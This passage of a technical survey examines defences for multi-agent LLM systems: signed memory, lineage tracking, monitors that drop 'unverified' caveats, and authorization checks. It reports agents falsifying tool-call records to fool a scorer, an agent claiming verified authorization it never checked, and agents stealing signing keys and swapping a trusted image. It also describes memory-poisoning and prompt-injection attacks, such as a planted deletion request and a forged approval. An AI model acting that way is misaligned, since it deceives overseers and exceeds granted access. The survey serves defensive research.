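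### Every route into the context needs a check

Text also reaches a model by routes other than memory. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, considers an attacker who can write memory records or influence what tools return. The model receives both, along with its system prompt, as one sequence of text. Signing only the memory leaves tool outputs unprotected. If the severity record is signed but the scanner's alert is not, an attacker can change the alert, and A will write a wrong rating with a valid signature. Messages, tickets, shared files and web pages need checks for the same reason.

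Careful reading by the model cannot replace these checks, because a claim of authority inside a memory record is only more text. Leong stored a casual request to delete files. It gave a reason but claimed no authority, and all ten models tested acted on it. How often this happens depends heavily on the wording and the scoring. Across 50 wordings and 29 models, an average of 1.2% of trials led to deletion under the scoring rule Leong fixed in advance, and 12.9% under a rule that also counted deleting a folder that contained the protected one. The second rule seems closer to the real harm, but Leong chose it after seeing the data.

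Leong then put the check in separate software, which refused all 750 forged, altered, replayed and unsigned records before any model could read them. Leong notes that this shows fixed rules work as written, but not how they would hold up against an attacker who adapts. A separate set of 473 attacks found one flaw in the software, which has since been repaired. In longer conversations with 37 models, replacing unsigned content with a notice reduced the average rate of deletion calls from 45.2% to 2.5%. These results come from a revised version of the paper that withdraws several claims in the August 2026 original. The results are hard to verify because the revised version comes without code or data.

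Much of what agents need to read, such as ordinary web pages and customers' emails, has no signature that their software could use. A research agent that refused all such material would have little to work with. A gateway can tag each tool output as it arrives, which shows later readers where the text came from and that nobody has changed it since, but does not make the text reliable. An operator might therefore require the original author's signature for assignments and severity ratings, and accept gateway tags for background material.

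A trusted name can also point to untrusted content. OpenAI reports that from 9 July, agents got Artifactory to store their own content under the name of a trusted software image used in testing. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran this content. A program that requested the image by name would have received the agents' version, but it could have detected the swap if it had recorded the genuine image's digest.

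### Signatures on the agents' message board

The agents on the July 2026 message board had the same problem with each other, because the board did not authenticate the names they chose for themselves. According to METR, one agent reported at around 07:00 UTC on 13 July that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. An agent coordinating others then published a public key and began signing messages. METR believes it did so largely to prove its identity when it told others to go ahead, wait or stop.

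By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. That was less than 1% of the 63,363 messages METR counted, excluding files. But most of the unsigned messages were sent before the scheme existed, and many more signed messages followed after the period METR studied. The low share is therefore a poor measure of how readily agents adopted signing once they knew of it.

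The scheme relied on trust on first use, in which readers accept the first key they see under a name. Nothing connected that key to an identity established earlier. If an impostor had published a key under B's name before B did, everyone else would have taken the impostor for B. After a key was accepted, a valid signature showed only that the same key holder was still writing.

The agents also verified signatures inconsistently. One checked the first signed message and two later ones before agreeing to a plan. Another considered whether to verify a signature, ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on signed authorization. An unchecked signature offers no protection, so software should check signatures and withhold any content that fails.

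### Falsified records of tool calls

The transcripts that investigators relied on were also open to falsification. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, just over 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some known cases, and it cannot rule out subtler falsification. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human readers.

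OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but METR guesses that a model checking the agents' work would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report was outside its task, so the difference remains unexplained.

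Signing the transcripts afterwards would not have solved the problem, because the component that writes the log will sign a false record if it receives a false result. Calls and their results have to be recorded where agents cannot interfere with either.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. To estimate how much was missing, METR sampled 100 messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

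OpenAI collected the copy of the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered old messages but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a digest of the board to separate storage every hour, investigators could have checked directly for such changes.

### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature does not show that the content is true, as the overstated severities in Kanchi's queue illustrate. Leong found a similar limit with permissions, where an intermediary with a valid token for certain files got the agent to delete files covered by that token in 31 of 42 trials. Comparing a claim with an independent source can help, for instance by checking A's rating against an alert that the scanner signed. The operator has to pay for that second source, make sure it does not just repeat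 the first, and decide what to do when the two differ even though neither has been falsified.

A signature also does not show that the content is current. A version counter shows when a newer record exists, but a rating from 09:40 can be wrong by noon even if no one has written a new one. An expiry time forces the agent to check again. A short expiry time causes false blocks and extra work, while a long one lets outdated ratings through.

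An external timestamp prevents someone who steals a signing key from backdating records. A service outside the system signs each record's digest together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then. The thief cannot get a timestamp for an earlier date. The system then depends on that service being available. Sending digests in batches reduces the number of requests but makes the times less exact.

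Hash chains and external digests can expose entries that have gone missing from a log, but not actions that were never logged because the agent took an unrecorded route. Only a second record of the same events, such as the server's own log, could reveal such actions.

A compromised signer is the hardest case because its signatures still pass verification. With remote attestation, hardware signs a statement of which software a machine has started, so others can detect a replaced signing program. Attestation requires suitable hardware and a list of approved software that someone updates with every release. It also cannot detect an intruder who takes over approved software while it is running, or a planted instruction that misleads the model.

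Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key is useful. Sharma suggests replacing them every 30 to 90 days, but in SMSR each replacement invalidates everything the assistant has remembered. An operator could sign the old entries again with the new key, but would first have to decide which to trust. External timestamps help with that decision because they identify the entries that existed before the theft.

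An agent restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, may also repeat a request it has already made. Suppose A requests the escalation slot at 10:05, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint taken at 10:00. Every record in the checkpoint is authentic, but the request isn't among them, so A may send it again. Something similar happened in July 2026, when container resets returned agents to an earlier memory but, as METR notes, left their messages on the board.

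Ordinary software often handles repeated requests by recognizing identical ones. A language model may word its second request differently, so the server treats it as new. This may do little harm for a slot request, but it could mean paying twice for a payment request. A log of irreversible actions, kept outside the checkpoint, would let the software return the earlier result or require new authorization before the agent acts again. The software must write to the log before and after every such action. If a crash occurs between the two entries, somebody still has to find out whether the action went through.

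## Following provenance from stored state to an action

A signature protects a single entry as its author wrote it. When an agent's language model summarizes five entries, the software signs the summary as a new entry on the agent's behalf. That signature is valid and identifies the right agent, but it contains no information about the five original entries.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attack that starts with misleading text on a web page. An agent reads the page during ordinary work and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent finds the note and acts on it. Every signature check passes because the agent did write the note.

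### From an alert to the escalation slot

Lineage, the record of which inputs an item came from, closes part of this gap. Software can store lineage as a graph in which each item is a node and an arrow runs from each input to whatever an agent made from it. Inputs always exist before the items made from them, so the arrows never form a loop, and anyone can trace an item back to its original sources.

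The usual rule for such a graph is cautious: a derived item is trusted no more than its least trusted input. If *W*(*x*) is the trust that the operator places in the writer of item *x*, and *x* has the inputs *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

*T*(*x*) = min(*W*(*x*), *T*(*p*₁), …, *T*(*p*ₙ)).

Suppose the operator of the incident queue assigns level 2 to the malware scanner and the queue software, level 1 to agents, and level 0 to text from outside the company. A's ticket for incident 17 contains a scanner alert and an email from a customer, who claims that the payment servers are down. A summarizes both and raises the severity to 4 because of the summary. The queue then compares this severity with that of B's incident, which is 3.

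| Item | Inputs | Writer's level | Item's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alert | none | 2 | 2 |
| Customer's email | none | 0 | 0 |
| A's summary | alert, email | 1 | 0 |
| Severity 4 for incident 17 | summary | 1 | 0 |
| Decision to give A the slot | both severities | 2 | 0 |

The email's level carries through to the slot. If the queue requires at least level 1 to assign the slot, it won't assign it, even though every signature verifies. Without the email, the summary and everything after it would be at level 1.

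These levels are upper limits and do not measure truth. An overstated 4 based on the alert alone would be at level 1, and the queue would accept it.

The graph is also useful for repairs. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents developed new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. An idealized repair that also removed everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it. Such a repair requires lineage to identify the derived skills.

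### How the rule comes to distrust nearly everything

Low trust spreads easily through a graph, and the rule cannot raise it again. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the items agents read come from outside the company and that each summary draws on ten independent items. The chance that a summary contains nothing from outside is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and for a report that draws on ten such summaries it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. After a few rounds of summarizing, there is almost nothing left that agents are allowed to act on.

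The rule also gives outsiders a new way to cause delays. The choice of who gets the slot depends on both ratings, so the email in A's ticket delays B as well, although nothing is wrong with B's rating. The queue could avoid this by using A's most recent rating that met the required level.

The summary ends up at level 0 even if A read the email and ignored it, partly because software cannot easily tell which inputs influenced the model.

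One remedy is to check the source of each argument in a tool call instead of the model's whole context. For a bank transfer, the recipient would have to come from a source authorized to supply it, such as a verified bill, and an untrusted note elsewhere in the context would not matter. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 scripted actions with both trusted and untrusted material in the context. A gate that treated the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13 legitimate actions. Checking each argument allowed 9 of them and still blocked every value that came from the attacker.

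Another remedy is endorsement, in which a person or service with authority over a particular fact vouches for it and the software raises that fact's level. For example, the engineer on call could confirm that incident 17 is a 4, and the queue would accept that rating despite the email. The endorsement should cover only the rating, because endorsing the whole summary would make the customer's other claims trusted too.

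The endorser is then a new point of failure. An attacker who can persuade the engineer, or steal the engineer's credentials, no longer needs to defeat the lineage graph. An engineer who receives 50 requests a day may start approving them out of habit, as users of coding agents do. Agents should not endorse their own summaries, because that would undo the rule. A monitoring agent that has read only A's summary is little better, because it has no independent evidence.

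### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, tracks the lineage of entries in an agent's long-term memory. When an agent saves an entry, the system records the entry's writer, time, inputs and trust label, and signs them together with the content, so the signature protects the label too. It also adds the entry to a Merkle log, a tree of hashes that lets an auditor confirm that an entry is in the log without reading the rest.

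MemLineage gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new entry. The simplest method assigns a weight of 1 to everything in the model's context, which amounts to the cautious rule. Another method has a second language model estimate the weights. The labels run from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for external material, so a higher label means more risk. A new entry *c* takes the highest label among the inputs *p* whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

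label(*c*) = max { label(*p*) : weight(*p*, *c*) > τ }.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches the end of a chain of summaries if every weight along the chain exceeds τ. This condition fails in one of their scripted examples, where the first weight is 0.9 and each later weight is 70% of the one before (0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22). With τ = 0.3, the label reaches the fourth summary but not the fifth. No input to the fifth summary exceeds the threshold, so the software labels it as fully trusted by default.

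A gate reads these labels before any sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing email. It takes them from markers that the software places around each memory entry, not from the model's account of which entries it used. Depending on the operator's settings, the gate can refuse the action, prompt the user, have the agent retry without the untrusted entry, or replace an untrusted argument with a trusted one. Agents can still use external material to answer questions.

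The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the whole design and controls at least one source the agent reads, such as a web page or another agent's messages. It excludes attackers who can tamper with the software that runs the agent or steal signing keys, as OpenAI's agents did from Artifactory.

The main test covered three kinds of hostile memory entry. The table shows whether the attack succeeded.

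| How the entry got into memory | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker wrote it without a registered key | yes | no | no |
| It arrived by a permitted route, under the agent's key | yes | yes | no |
| The agent wrote it as a summary of hostile text | yes | yes | no |

The test used scripts to replay fixed attacks, with no language model involved. The results therefore confirm that the software follows its rules, but they do not measure how often real agents would be deceived by such attacks.

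Smaller tests used live models. In one, an agent summarized an outside document and used the summary in its next session. GPT-5.3-Codex made the unauthorized call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Another test used six pairs, each consisting of a user task and an attack, from the banking section of AgentDojo, a public benchmark. An agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned carried out all six attacks without a defence and none with MemLineage.

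When the gate only refused hostile payments, the agent completed 2 of the users' 6 tasks, the same number as without a defence. Replacing the attacker's recipient or amount with a trusted value raised this to 4. The trusted values came from the benchmark's answer data, and a real banking agent would need an authenticated source for them.

Ouyang and Hou also demonstrated ways around the default settings. If the software has no record of an entry's inputs, or an attacker keeps the hostile input's weight below the threshold, the software treats the entry as trusted and allows the action. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action that depends on an entry without recorded inputs, but it also blocks harmless cases, such as an email that the user had asked the agent to remember to send.

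### Labels that rewriting cannot raise

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that an agent's authority to act on a stored item should depend only on where the item came from. The item's wording and estimates of influence are both unreliable guides, because the agent's own summary can make a hostile instruction look like an ordinary note. A trusted tool may also repeat text that an attacker supplied, and several planted items may seem to confirm each other.

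In Louck's design, TMA-NM, software labels each item on arrival according to the channel that delivered it. Anything an agent or tool makes from untrusted items is also untrusted. This is the cautious rule again, so the design needs endorsement to be usable. Under endorsement, an agent may act on an untrusted value only if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a bank, confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

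Louck tested five defences on eight models from six companies. A direct attack stores a hostile instruction unchanged, while a disguised attack uses a summary, a trusted tool or false confirmation.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
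| Tracking data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column covers only legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. When nobody had confirmed a legitimate action, TMA-NM always stopped to ask the user. In a separate test without the endorsement step, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

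The lineage defence in the table is Louck's own version, not MemLineage itself, and it treats items with unclear inputs as trusted. A stricter version stopped every attack that used a summary but let through 74% of those that used a trusted tool's output. MemLineage's simplest setting counts everything in the context as an input, so it is more like TMA-NM than a reader would infer from the 47%.

Louck also presents a machine-checked proof. In the first part, the rules are written in TLA⁺, a language for specifying how a system changes step by step, and a program called a model checker tries every possible sequence of steps. With three memory slots, up to two sessions and two confirming sources required, the system can reach 3,270 states, and no untrusted item has caused an action without endorsement in any of them.

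To go beyond this small case, Louck had the checker start from every state that satisfies the rule, including states the system could never reach, and confirm that no single step breaks it. Only four kinds of step matter:

- Writing fills an empty slot, so it cannot change an item that has already led to an action.
- Rewriting changes an item's text and recorded inputs, neither of which the gate reads.
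- Endorsing requires two independent trusted sources.
- Acting requires the very condition that the rule states.

The checker covered the small model. A handwritten argument, which no program has checked, extends the result to any number of items and sessions.

The gate tests for the same condition that the proof sets out to establish, so the proof mainly shows that no other step can bypass the gate. It assumes that every item receives the right label on arrival and that the gate can identify which stored items led to the choice of a payment's recipient. It also assumes that the two confirming sources are independent. Two registers that copy from the same web page would satisfy the rule without adding any evidence, much as two language models with the same errors would. Louck excludes memory shared between agents, so the proof does not directly cover a queue like the one A and B share.

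### Who permitted the action, and where its data came from

An agent can have permission for every step it takes and still send data where it should not go. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory of names. Both steps are routine, but the "check" is actually a credential, and whoever controls the domain can now read it.

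The AGATE system requires each tool call to pass two checks. The first looks for authorization, either in the operator's settings or in an approval that the surrounding software has recorded. A sentence in a document claiming that the user approved something does not count. The second check establishes where the call's data came from and whether data from that source may go to this destination. In the DNS example, the agent may have permission to update the record, but the second check can refuse the call if the file is a registered source and the domain is outside the trusted area.

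AGATE traces data by storing hashes of 12-character passages from the material an agent reads and checking later calls for the same passages. OpenAgentFlow also compares outgoing content with stored values.

The evaluation includes 153 records of attack chains, each documenting an attack scenario and how agents responded, including cases where they refused. Zhang and colleagues use the records to describe how agents behave without AGATE, so the total is not a count of attacks that AGATE blocked. Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the wording revealed it, and in 23 of 52 when it was hidden in routine-looking work. The two batches used different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the difference. For some later records, the researchers kept only attacks that had worked on at least one of two platforms, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks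 succeed in general.

The evidence on blocking is weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 scenarios with simulated business tools on two platforms. AGATE could only record its findings on the first, but could refuse calls on the second. The agent made the targeted call in all 12 scenarios on the first platform and in 2 on the second. However, the instruction that delivered each scenario's content reached the agents only on the first platform, which could explain much of the difference.

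One of those 2 calls was a legitimate message. The other exposed a weakness in the matching. An agent cleaning up a mailbox found a forged note saying that the user had approved permanent deletion. AGATE blocked a call because data in the call matched a registered source, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and the deletion call went through. The tool was simulated, so no mail was lost.

AGATE also refuses some calls it should allow. In 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, it made eight refusals, spread across six of the scenarios. Five blocked ordinary reuse of a file's contents, two happened because AGATE mistook one file for another with a matching name, and only one correctly applied the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the tasks failed as a result.

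Looser matching would catch more rewritten data but would also block more legitimate reuse, because copying a passage from a file into a report looks the same whether or not an attacker asked for it. Stricter matching would do the reverse. AGATE had been searching the written description of each command as well as the command itself, and leaving out the description removed four false blocks without this trade-off. MemLineage and TMA-NM must also connect an action's arguments to stored items, so rewritten arguments could be a problem for them too.

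### When the word "unverified" disappears

Many agents use ordinary prose to pass on information and say how reliable it is. For example, one agent might write that an action is authorized but that nobody has verified this, and another might drop the caveat when summarizing the message. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how a monitoring agent's decisions change when such a caveat is lost.

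Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable if properly authorized but risky otherwise, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Each request came with one of four notes, and the monitoring agent had to approve or refuse the request.

| Condition | Note to the monitor |
|---|---|
| No claim | no statement about authorization |
| Label visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
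| Label lost | "this action is authorized" |
| Verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

A bare assertion is no better evidence than one marked as unverified, so a careful monitor would treat the second and third notes alike. The next table shows the approval rate for the 40 risky requests. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the rate is the share of sampled answers that approved the request, and for the other models, the average probability they assigned to approving.

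| Monitor | No claim | Label visible | Label lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
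| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Losing the label raised approval from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 6% to 99% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the label, most monitors approved the request about as often as when the note called it verified, even though "verified" was only a word in the note that anyone could have written.

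The label worked as a warning for only four of the eleven monitors, namely Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The other seven approved more often when given an unverified claim than when given none. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% to 99%. Preserving the label would achieve almost nothing with a monitor like that.

Removing the label also removed the name of the agent making the claim, which may account for part of the measured effect. Hu tested this by varying the wording. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of requests when the note included the word "unverified" but 87% when it stated only that the requester had reported the authorization. Naming the source is therefore a poor substitute for stating whether anyone has checked the claim.

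The effect was smaller on WildGuard and ATBench, two outside collections of harmful requests, where the note kept the phrase "a supervisor reports" and lost only the label. Averaged over nine models, approval rose from 22.5% to 29.8% on WildGuard and from 62.9% to 73.5% on ATBench. Many of these requests are harmful whoever authorizes them, so the label has less influence on whether models approve them.

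### How often summarizing removes the label

Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether the warning had survived in 60 summaries and 250 compressed memory notes. They usually agreed, but there were no human labels to check their judgments against. Between 10% and 13% of the summaries lost the warning entirely, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest summarizer, wrote nearly all of those. The compressed notes lost it far more often.

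| Model compressing the note | Warning lost | Lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the worst record here, but it kept the warning in all 12 of its summaries. The task, and perhaps the length limit, seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Lin and colleagues describe a related finding from another study, in which stored notes sometimes made a user's claim sound more certain than the user had.

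Hu then combined the steps. One model summarized each message, a second compressed the summary for storage, and a monitoring agent decided whether to approve the request. The three monitors tested approved between 0% and 5% of risky requests with the label in place, and between 57% and 81% after the two rewriting steps.

The rates were low with the label in place partly because it made the monitors more cautious about every request, without helping them tell risky requests from safe ones. Hu also included 16 routine requests that deserved approval. The monitors rejected between 47% and 100% of these while the label was visible, and none after the rewriting.

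Repairing the text helped only partly. With a better summarizer, some form of the warning survived 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the two monitors tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorization in the main sentence and mention at the end that verification was unavailable. In 15 cases where the warning had disappeared, adding it back at the end lowered approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but the approval rate was still 41% or more.

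An instruction to accept only verified authorization removed the effect of losing the label for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. It increased the effect for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it made Llama-3.1-8B reject many safe requests even when the note included the word "verified". Most of these models are small. Hu did not test the larger models that companies such as Anthropic use as monitors, and those may handle caveats better.

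### Why monitoring and provenance need each other

A monitoring agent can judge a claim only from the information it receives, so it may approve an action it would have refused had it known the claim's provenance. Suppose A tells a planning agent that B has agreed to let A lower the severity of B's incident, and nobody checks this. If the planning agent then records B's agreement as fact in its summary, a monitor that reads the summary has no reason to doubt it. Kanchi's judge would be harder to mislead because it receives the assignment record directly.

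Provenance in turn depends on monitoring. A provenance label gives no protection if the component making the decision ignores it, as several of Hu's monitors did. A monitor's verdict can also lose its qualifications when another agent summarizes it. If a monitor reports that it found no problem with A's edit but did not check who owns the incident, the next agent may write only that the edit passed review.

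### Keeping the label outside the text

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to each claim, so that summarizing the text cannot remove it, but did not build or test such a system. Louck's work offers some support. In one test, TMA-NM ran on top of Mem0, a memory product that rewrites entries as it stores them. The labels survived because TMA-NM kept them in its own record. Attackers succeeded in half of the episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through in both cases. Leong's results with a separate checking program also offer some support.

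However, even with the label moved out of the text, the system still has to work out which claims it applies to after a model has combined them. If a summary contains five claims and one is unverified, a single label would mark all five as unverified, as the cautious rule does. Labelling each claim separately would preserve more useful information, but would require matching each claim to its source. A language model doing this can make mistakes or follow instructions planted in the text.

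The label also has to reach the decision-maker in a form it cannot overlook. If software turns the label back into words for a monitoring agent, the agent may ignore it, just as Gemma-2-9B approved 89% of requests marked as unverified. A fixed check that blocks any sensitive action lacking verified authorization avoids this problem.

The system also needs a rule for items with no label. By default, MemLineage marks an entry as trusted when it finds no input that influenced the entry enough. This builds into code the same mistake that Hu's monitors made with text. Treating every unlabelled item as unverified would be safer, but someone would then have to endorse old records, and anything from programs that do not supply labels, before an agent could use them for a sensitive action.

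## Combining both defences with a separate authorization check

Neither a monitoring agent's approval nor a valid signature is permission to act, since the approval is a judgment and the signature identifies an author. Even if a monitoring agent finds A's edit to B's incident harmless, the incident still belongs to B, and permission has to come from someone entitled to give it, such as the manager who assigns the incidents. *AIRGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to everything an agent reads during its work. This material may inform the agent, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize an action with side effects.

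Surapani and colleagues describe the authorization decision as the point where two graphs meet. One graph traces authority from the person who delegated the task to the agent that makes the tool call, and the other traces the content that led to the call back to its sources. A combined design evaluates both graphs at the tool call, in a component that the agent cannot alter.

### One request through the combined design

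Suppose the manager assigns incident 17 to A, a scanner alert arrives, and A wants to set the severity to 2.

1. **Verified state.** Before A reads the alert and the current ratings, software checks their tags and versions and withholds any record that fails.
2. **Lineage.** The software records the alert as an input to A's new rating and works out how far the queue may trust the result.
3. **Monitoring agent.** A language model receives the proposed change, the assignment and the original alert, and can object.
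4. **Task-bound token.** The assignment service has given A a signed token that allows one change to the severity of incident 17, by A, before 10:00.
5. **Reference monitor.** The queue's fixed code compares the request with the token, looks up the owner in the assignment record, and refuses the change if the lineage level is too low or the monitoring agent has objected.
6. **Recorded effect.** The queue writes the new severity, adds an entry to a log that A cannot reach, and sends a digest of the log to separate storage.

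The monitoring agent can block a change but cannot permit one, so A gains no new authority by misleading it. The reference monitor also has to check the call's arguments, because editing incident 17 and editing B's incident use the same tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) identifies this check as the one that agent frameworks lack.

The next table shows what each step could catch if all the other checks failed but the queue still acted on that step's result.

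| Step | Could catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verified state | somebody changes B's stored 3 to a 1 in the database | A overstates its own severity as 4 |
| Lineage | A's 4 depends on a customer's email | A's 4 depends only on an alert that A misread |
| Monitoring agent | A lowers B's severity, or claims a 4 that the alert does not support | anything the model misjudges |
| Task-bound token | A uses its token on B's incident | a thief with the signing key makes a token for B's incident |
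| Reference monitor's lookup | A edits B's incident, even with a forged token | A overstates its own severity |
| Recorded effect | nothing in advance, but the log shows who made a change | a change made by a route that nobody records |

An overstated 4 that cites a genuine alert passes every step except possibly the monitoring agent's check. The steps are also less independent than the table suggests. The queue software carries out most of them, so an intruder who controls it can defeat all of those steps at once.

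*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar combination of authenticated sources, authorization for each action and an independent check of the facts, but does not evaluate it. The available experiments cover only parts of the design.

### A pipeline with a compromised validator

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when review fails but a separate authorization check remains. A Supervisor, a fixed program, passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor in turn. The Researcher gathers information, the Validator approves or rejects the task, and the Executor acts on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator use the same language model. Of the 60 tasks, 36 are legitimate and 24 are not, and the study ran the whole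 set three times.

When the authorization check is on, the Executor requires a signed, single-use token for the task and looks up the proposed action in a policy.

In the first attack, memory poisoning, a hostile routine replaces the Validator, approves every task and signs valid tokens with a stolen key. In the second, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieves a document containing a false claim that the task is already approved, and the Validator reads the Researcher's summary.

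| Attack | Authorization check | Validator bypassed or misled | Unauthorized tasks executed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | off | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Agent hijacking | on | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The informative result is that the Executor refused every unauthorized task in the first attack, although each arrived with an approval and a valid token. The 100% figure does not measure how easily a language model can be misled, because the hostile routine never calls one. When the researchers did try to mislead the model, it approved none of the unauthorized tasks, so the authorization check had nothing to stop.

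To find out which part of the check was responsible, Safin and colleagues switched the token and the policy lookup on and off separately. They ran each of the four combinations once on the 60 tasks, against an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone was no better than no protection, as expected with a stolen key, while the policy lookup alone worked as well as both together. They did not test attackers without the key, against whom a token should prevent forgery and reuse.

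The original policy copied the labels the researchers used to score the tasks, so it was bound to stop every unauthorized one. The researchers therefore repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels, and again no unauthorized task got through. But the same group wrote this list, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. An organization's own policy will contain mistakes, and the experiment cannot show how much harm those mistakes would allow.

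### Sending, signing and executing

Zhu and colleagues separate three relations that often get mixed up:

- Communication determines which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- Authorization determines which principals can jointly approve an action.
- Execution determines which agents can request the action from a tool, and whether the tool checks for approval first.

In the incident queue, A can deliver a message in which B agrees to a lower severity. Delivering the message does not authorize A to approve the change, and B's approval does not by itself change the queue.

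For an action *x*, let 𝒬ₓ be the collection of signer sets that are sufficient to approve it. Let *S*(π) be the principals whose verified signatures appear in a proof π. The tool accepts the proof if

Bindₓ(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ ∃*Q* ∈ 𝒬ₓ : *Q* ⊆ *S*(π).

That is, the signatures must refer to this exact action and version, they must be recent enough, and they must include at least one complete signer set. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such set,

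κ(*x*) = min { |*Q*| : *Q* ∈ 𝒬ₓ }.

Suppose changing the owner's severity rating requires signatures from any two of B, the shift lead *L* and the manager *M*. Then 𝒬ₓ = {{B, *L*}, {B, *M*}, {*L*, *M*}} and κ(*x*) = 2, so an attacker needs two compromised signers to get a false claim approved.

This holds only if each signer controls a separate key and honest signers never sign unsupported claims. If two signers are agents running on related models, one misleading message might convince both, and the protection would be closer to that of a single signer.

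In one experiment, models received false claims with invalid proofs of approval. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool executed none of these requests, as its design guarantees. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers told the model the true state, and it chose a safe next step every time.

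The tool cannot detect that a claim is false if its proof is valid. In a separate test, Llama 4 Maverick never acted on a false claim when too few signers were compromised, but always did when enough were, and the tool accepted the proof each time. The researchers chose this model partly because it behaved as expected in a pilot, so the result illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of how often models in general would act this way.

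Signs of authority can also make a model less careful. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claims carried authenticated, delegated authority. It acted on true claims more often by a similar amount, so the credential increased its trust without helping it tell true claims from false ones.

A message's route mattered little when its final wording stayed the same, and none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, one pair of routes differed by 33 points for GPT-5.4 but not at all for Nemotron. This fits Hu's finding that summaries lose important caveats, and it is a reason to carry approvals as signed data outside the message text.

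### Permission that ends before the effect

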